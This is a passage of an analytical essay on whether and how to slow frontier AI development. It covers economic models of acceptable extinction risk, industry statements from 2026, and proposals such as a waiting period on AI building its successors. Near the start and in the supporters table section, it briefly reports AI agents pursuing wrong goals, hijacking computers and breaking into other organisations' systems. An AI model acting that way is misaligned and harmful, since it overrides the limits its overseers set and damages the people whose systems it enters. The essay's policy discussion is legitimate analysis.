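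Safety advocates also think that safeguards are falling behind. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, AI agents pursuing the wrong goals could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The forecast is based on one small-scale incident, but people will be able to check it by September 2027.

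Competition makes it hard for any company to act on such worries. A company that pauses alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and because those rivals continue, the danger hardly falls. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race by themselves.

Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, says every AI company has both the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and faces "significant liability" if they cause harm. Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without asking competitors to do the same. His argument works for harms that a company can pay for. But a company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so liability gives it too little reason to guard against the largest disasters.

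### How much risk would faster growth justify?

Charles Jones tried to calculate when the gains from AI are worth a chance of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), he supposes that using AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He admits that he made up the 1 percent. Estimates of what people will pay to avoid dying suggest that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an American, or six times the $40,000 that the average person consumes in a year. The risk therefore costs less than the growth is worth:

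1% × 6 = 6%, which is less than 10%

At a risk of 2 percent a year, the cost is 12 percent and people should switch the AI off immediately.

Even if the AI carries only a 1 percent risk of extinction per year, people should eventually stop using it, because richer people have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar. Jones uses a number called γ (gamma) to measure how quickly extra income loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of their next dollar. If γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter, and if γ is 3, to an eighth. With γ = 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a total extinction risk of about one in three. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction.

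Jones then considers a one-time gamble on adopting AI, in which either everyone dies immediately or everyone enjoys the gains. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which the gamble is still better than ordinary growth of 2 percent a year.

| | Growth of 10% a year | The same, and the death rate halves | Infinite income at once | The same, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
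| γ close to 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, infinite income is hardly better than 10 percent growth because there is a limit to how good money can make life. On Jones's scale, a year of life is worth 6 today and can be worth at most 7. If incomes otherwise stood still, infinite income would justify a risk of up to one in seven. But with future years discounted, ordinary growth would provide about half of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

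The benefit of longer lives has no such limit, because dying of cancer and dying in a catastrophe are the same loss to the person who dies. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and makes people willing to accept far more risk. The accelerationist case is therefore much stronger if AI brings medical breakthroughs than if it only makes people rich.

Some of the results are hard to accept. If Jones gives more weight to future generations, the acceptable risk for γ = 2 in the last column rises from 30 to 91 percent, partly because longer lives mean a permanently faster-growing population. He treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, though he notes that many people think extinction is worse. His model implies that people in poor countries should be more willing to accept the risk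 than people in rich ones, but companies in rich countries are making the choice.

The model leaves out the option of waiting, which supporters of pacing propose. Jones says it may be best to delay AI until safety work has lowered the risk. By his figures, with γ = 2, a halved death rate and a 10 percent risk of extinction, a year's delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 9.5 percent. That reduction of about 0.5 points is close to the 0.4 points from the simple count of lives, so the dispute over pacing depends on whether a year's delay can reduce the risk by that much.

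### How fast should a risky technology spread?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. People learn about the danger over time. If disaster strikes, some industries cannot switch back.

In their example, the new technology raises growth from 2 percent to either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. It has a 20 percent chance of leading to a disaster, which would come after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using it by then could not give it up. By Bayes' rule, the estimated chance of disaster falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and to 3 percent after 40. It is therefore best to adopt the technology first in industries where the possible damage is smallest and add riskier ones as confidence in it grows. Full adoption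 takes about 40 years if growth rises to 2.6 percent and almost 60 if it rises to 3.8 percent.

A more productive technology should spread more slowly because it can also do more damage when something goes wrong. The size of this effect depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's extreme assumption that the damage grows as fast as the technology forever. At their discount rate of 4 percent a year, damage that starts at $1 a year has a total present cost of $71 if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8 percent. People who expect to repair the damage after a decade or two should adopt the technology much sooner.

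In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms left to themselves adopt the technology too fast because other people bear part of the harm. Taxes set separately for each industry would correct this, but regulators would need very detailed information to set them. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous industries until enough time has passed.

They assume that people learn about dangers just by waiting. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that if people learn by using AI, faster adoption is generally better, especially if they can reverse it. Gans's assumption fits most everyday uses of AI, but not a disaster that nobody survives to learn from. Hospitals, for example, can find out how often a diagnostic tool is wrong by using it alongside doctors. Both papers concern the spread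 of a technology, so they apply more to where to use today's models than to how fast to train new ones.

### How the companies changed their position in 2026

In 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman criticised it for missing most of the technical detail, including what should be paused. By July 2026 Altman was saying on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that AI progress might have to slow so that society could prepare. He said the difficulty was finding a way to slow down without shutting out competitors or appearing to collude.

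Both leading companies had asked for such an option in June. Anthropic wanted the world to be able "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*. OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

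On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number of signers later passed 1,300.

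In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it intended to release while it strengthened its test environments. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation. He argued that AI was beginning to help build its successors and that the Hugging Face attack showed what might follow. Slowing down for an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities, he wrote, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He proposed three steps:

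- AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

The second step may be illegal without government help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law. Altman answered the next day that companies could begin without an antitrust exemption. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he wrote that "pacing" did not mean "stopping" and that two dangers mattered: losing control to AI, and letting one company or country use it to dominate everyone else. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that a training run is safe, before runs it expects to make a model much more capable.

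### The proposed waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants laws covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and the general pace of frontier development.

The speed limit is the most specific proposal. Anthropic now bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on its successors for 14 days, except on safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it. He compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

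A waiting period sets a minimum length for each round of improvement, which in Ord's analysis is enough to keep progress from becoming infinite. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. The waiting period doesn't limit how much better each new model is, so progress could still be very fast. The rule also depends on someone inside the company checking what the newest model is doing, which is one reason for the embedded evaluators.

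### Who supports pacing and who opposes it

Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, and The Indian Express collected the reactions to the September essay.

| Person | Position | Reason or counterproposal |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "The direction is correct" | An industry-funded standards body would test models |
| Elon Musk | "Dario is right" | Competitors should get a week or two to examine each new model |
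| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Supports "deliberate pacing" | A handful of companies must not control it |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against a coordinated slowdown | Each company should make sure its own models are safe |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Against | Market forces are enough, without new laws |
| David Sacks, former Trump adviser | Against | Anthropic frightens people to win favourable rules |
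| Donald Trump | Against | Slowing down would help China |
| David Krueger, University of Montreal | Pacing is too weak | An immediate, indefinite and international moratorium |

LeCun's comparison of self-driving cars with teenage drivers suggests that the dangers may be further off than Amodei thinks. But AI doesn't need to be able to drive in order to hack, and AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers.

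Executives have been more willing to voice support for slowing AI development than to slow it themselves. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Trump's opposition hasn't been total. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

### Are the leading companies writing rules for themselves?

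Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. In April, Sacks said Anthropic was very good at releasing products and at "scaring people", and he thinks the company uses fear to get rules that suit it. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, supports independent testing but opposes restrictions that give the largest AI companies control, because he says protecting a commercial advantage "is not a 'safety goal'". A limit on the speed of development would also benefit whoever is ahead when it begins.

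Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made the sharpest version of the charge after Amodei's November essay. He argues that rules for companies with large legal departments would let incumbents write the rules and keep newcomers out. He adds that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off.

Amodei's proposals contain some good evidence against the charge. He wants a federal law to leave states free to pass stricter ones, and he says that obeying it should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. thezvi quotes both passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees with them. A company seeking to protect itself would normally ask for a single weak national law and immunity for anyone who follows it. Frontier rules also wouldn't affect most small companies, because they don't train frontier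 models.

The charge of regulatory capture is stronger when it concerns the future. A start-up that reached the frontier would become subject to the rules just as it began to threaten the incumbents. An agency with the power to halt a model also needs oversight from courts and legislators, even if its officials are honest. These are reasons to design the rules carefully, with narrow powers and outside review. Krueger's support for a moratorium is harder to explain as capture, because a moratorium would stop the leading companies too.

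### Why do they keep releasing models?

Critics also ask why companies that warn about speed continue to build. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 less than two weeks after Amodei's September essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work while both men called for a slower pace.

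Amodei answers that a leading company can improve safety practices at the others. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", so getting other companies to match them is too small a benefit to justify speeding up everyone.

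Anthropic has since given its critics part of what they wanted. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that he would extend it if safety work was going too slowly. The delay is real but small, since six weeks is about a third of the recent doubling time for METR's time horizon. Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends.

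Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but, as thezvi points out, he doesn't say whether he would want one if every country joined. Christiano would pause until alignment and security are much better. Anyone who thinks AI can be built safely at a moderate pace has less reason to wait, but Amodei mostly asserts that it can be, without arguing for it.

### Where the two sides agree

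Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that a company should slow down when it can't control its system. Huang says so, and Zuckerberg did so with Muse. They disagree with Amodei about who should make that judgement. Outside evaluators have wide support, including from Altman, Nadella and Dorsey, although thezvi notes that companies have not let evaluators see everything employees see, partly to protect trade secrets.

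Fist and Khan want the government to begin with steps that would be worth taking even if the risks prove overblown. They think good preparation might let AI improve faster and reach more people than it does today, which makes their plan attractive to accelerationists too.

Both sides can do more with existing AI models without waiting for newer ones. Pacing applies to the training of future systems and their use in AI research, so it needn't slow the spread of tools for breast-cancer screening or for matching patients to clinical trials. In his June essay, Amodei also asks regulators to accept new kinds of evidence so that medicines can reach patients sooner, which accelerationists have wanted for years. If trials and approvals are the main obstacle to new drugs, shortening them could save more lives in the next decade than a few extra months of progress in frontier AI.
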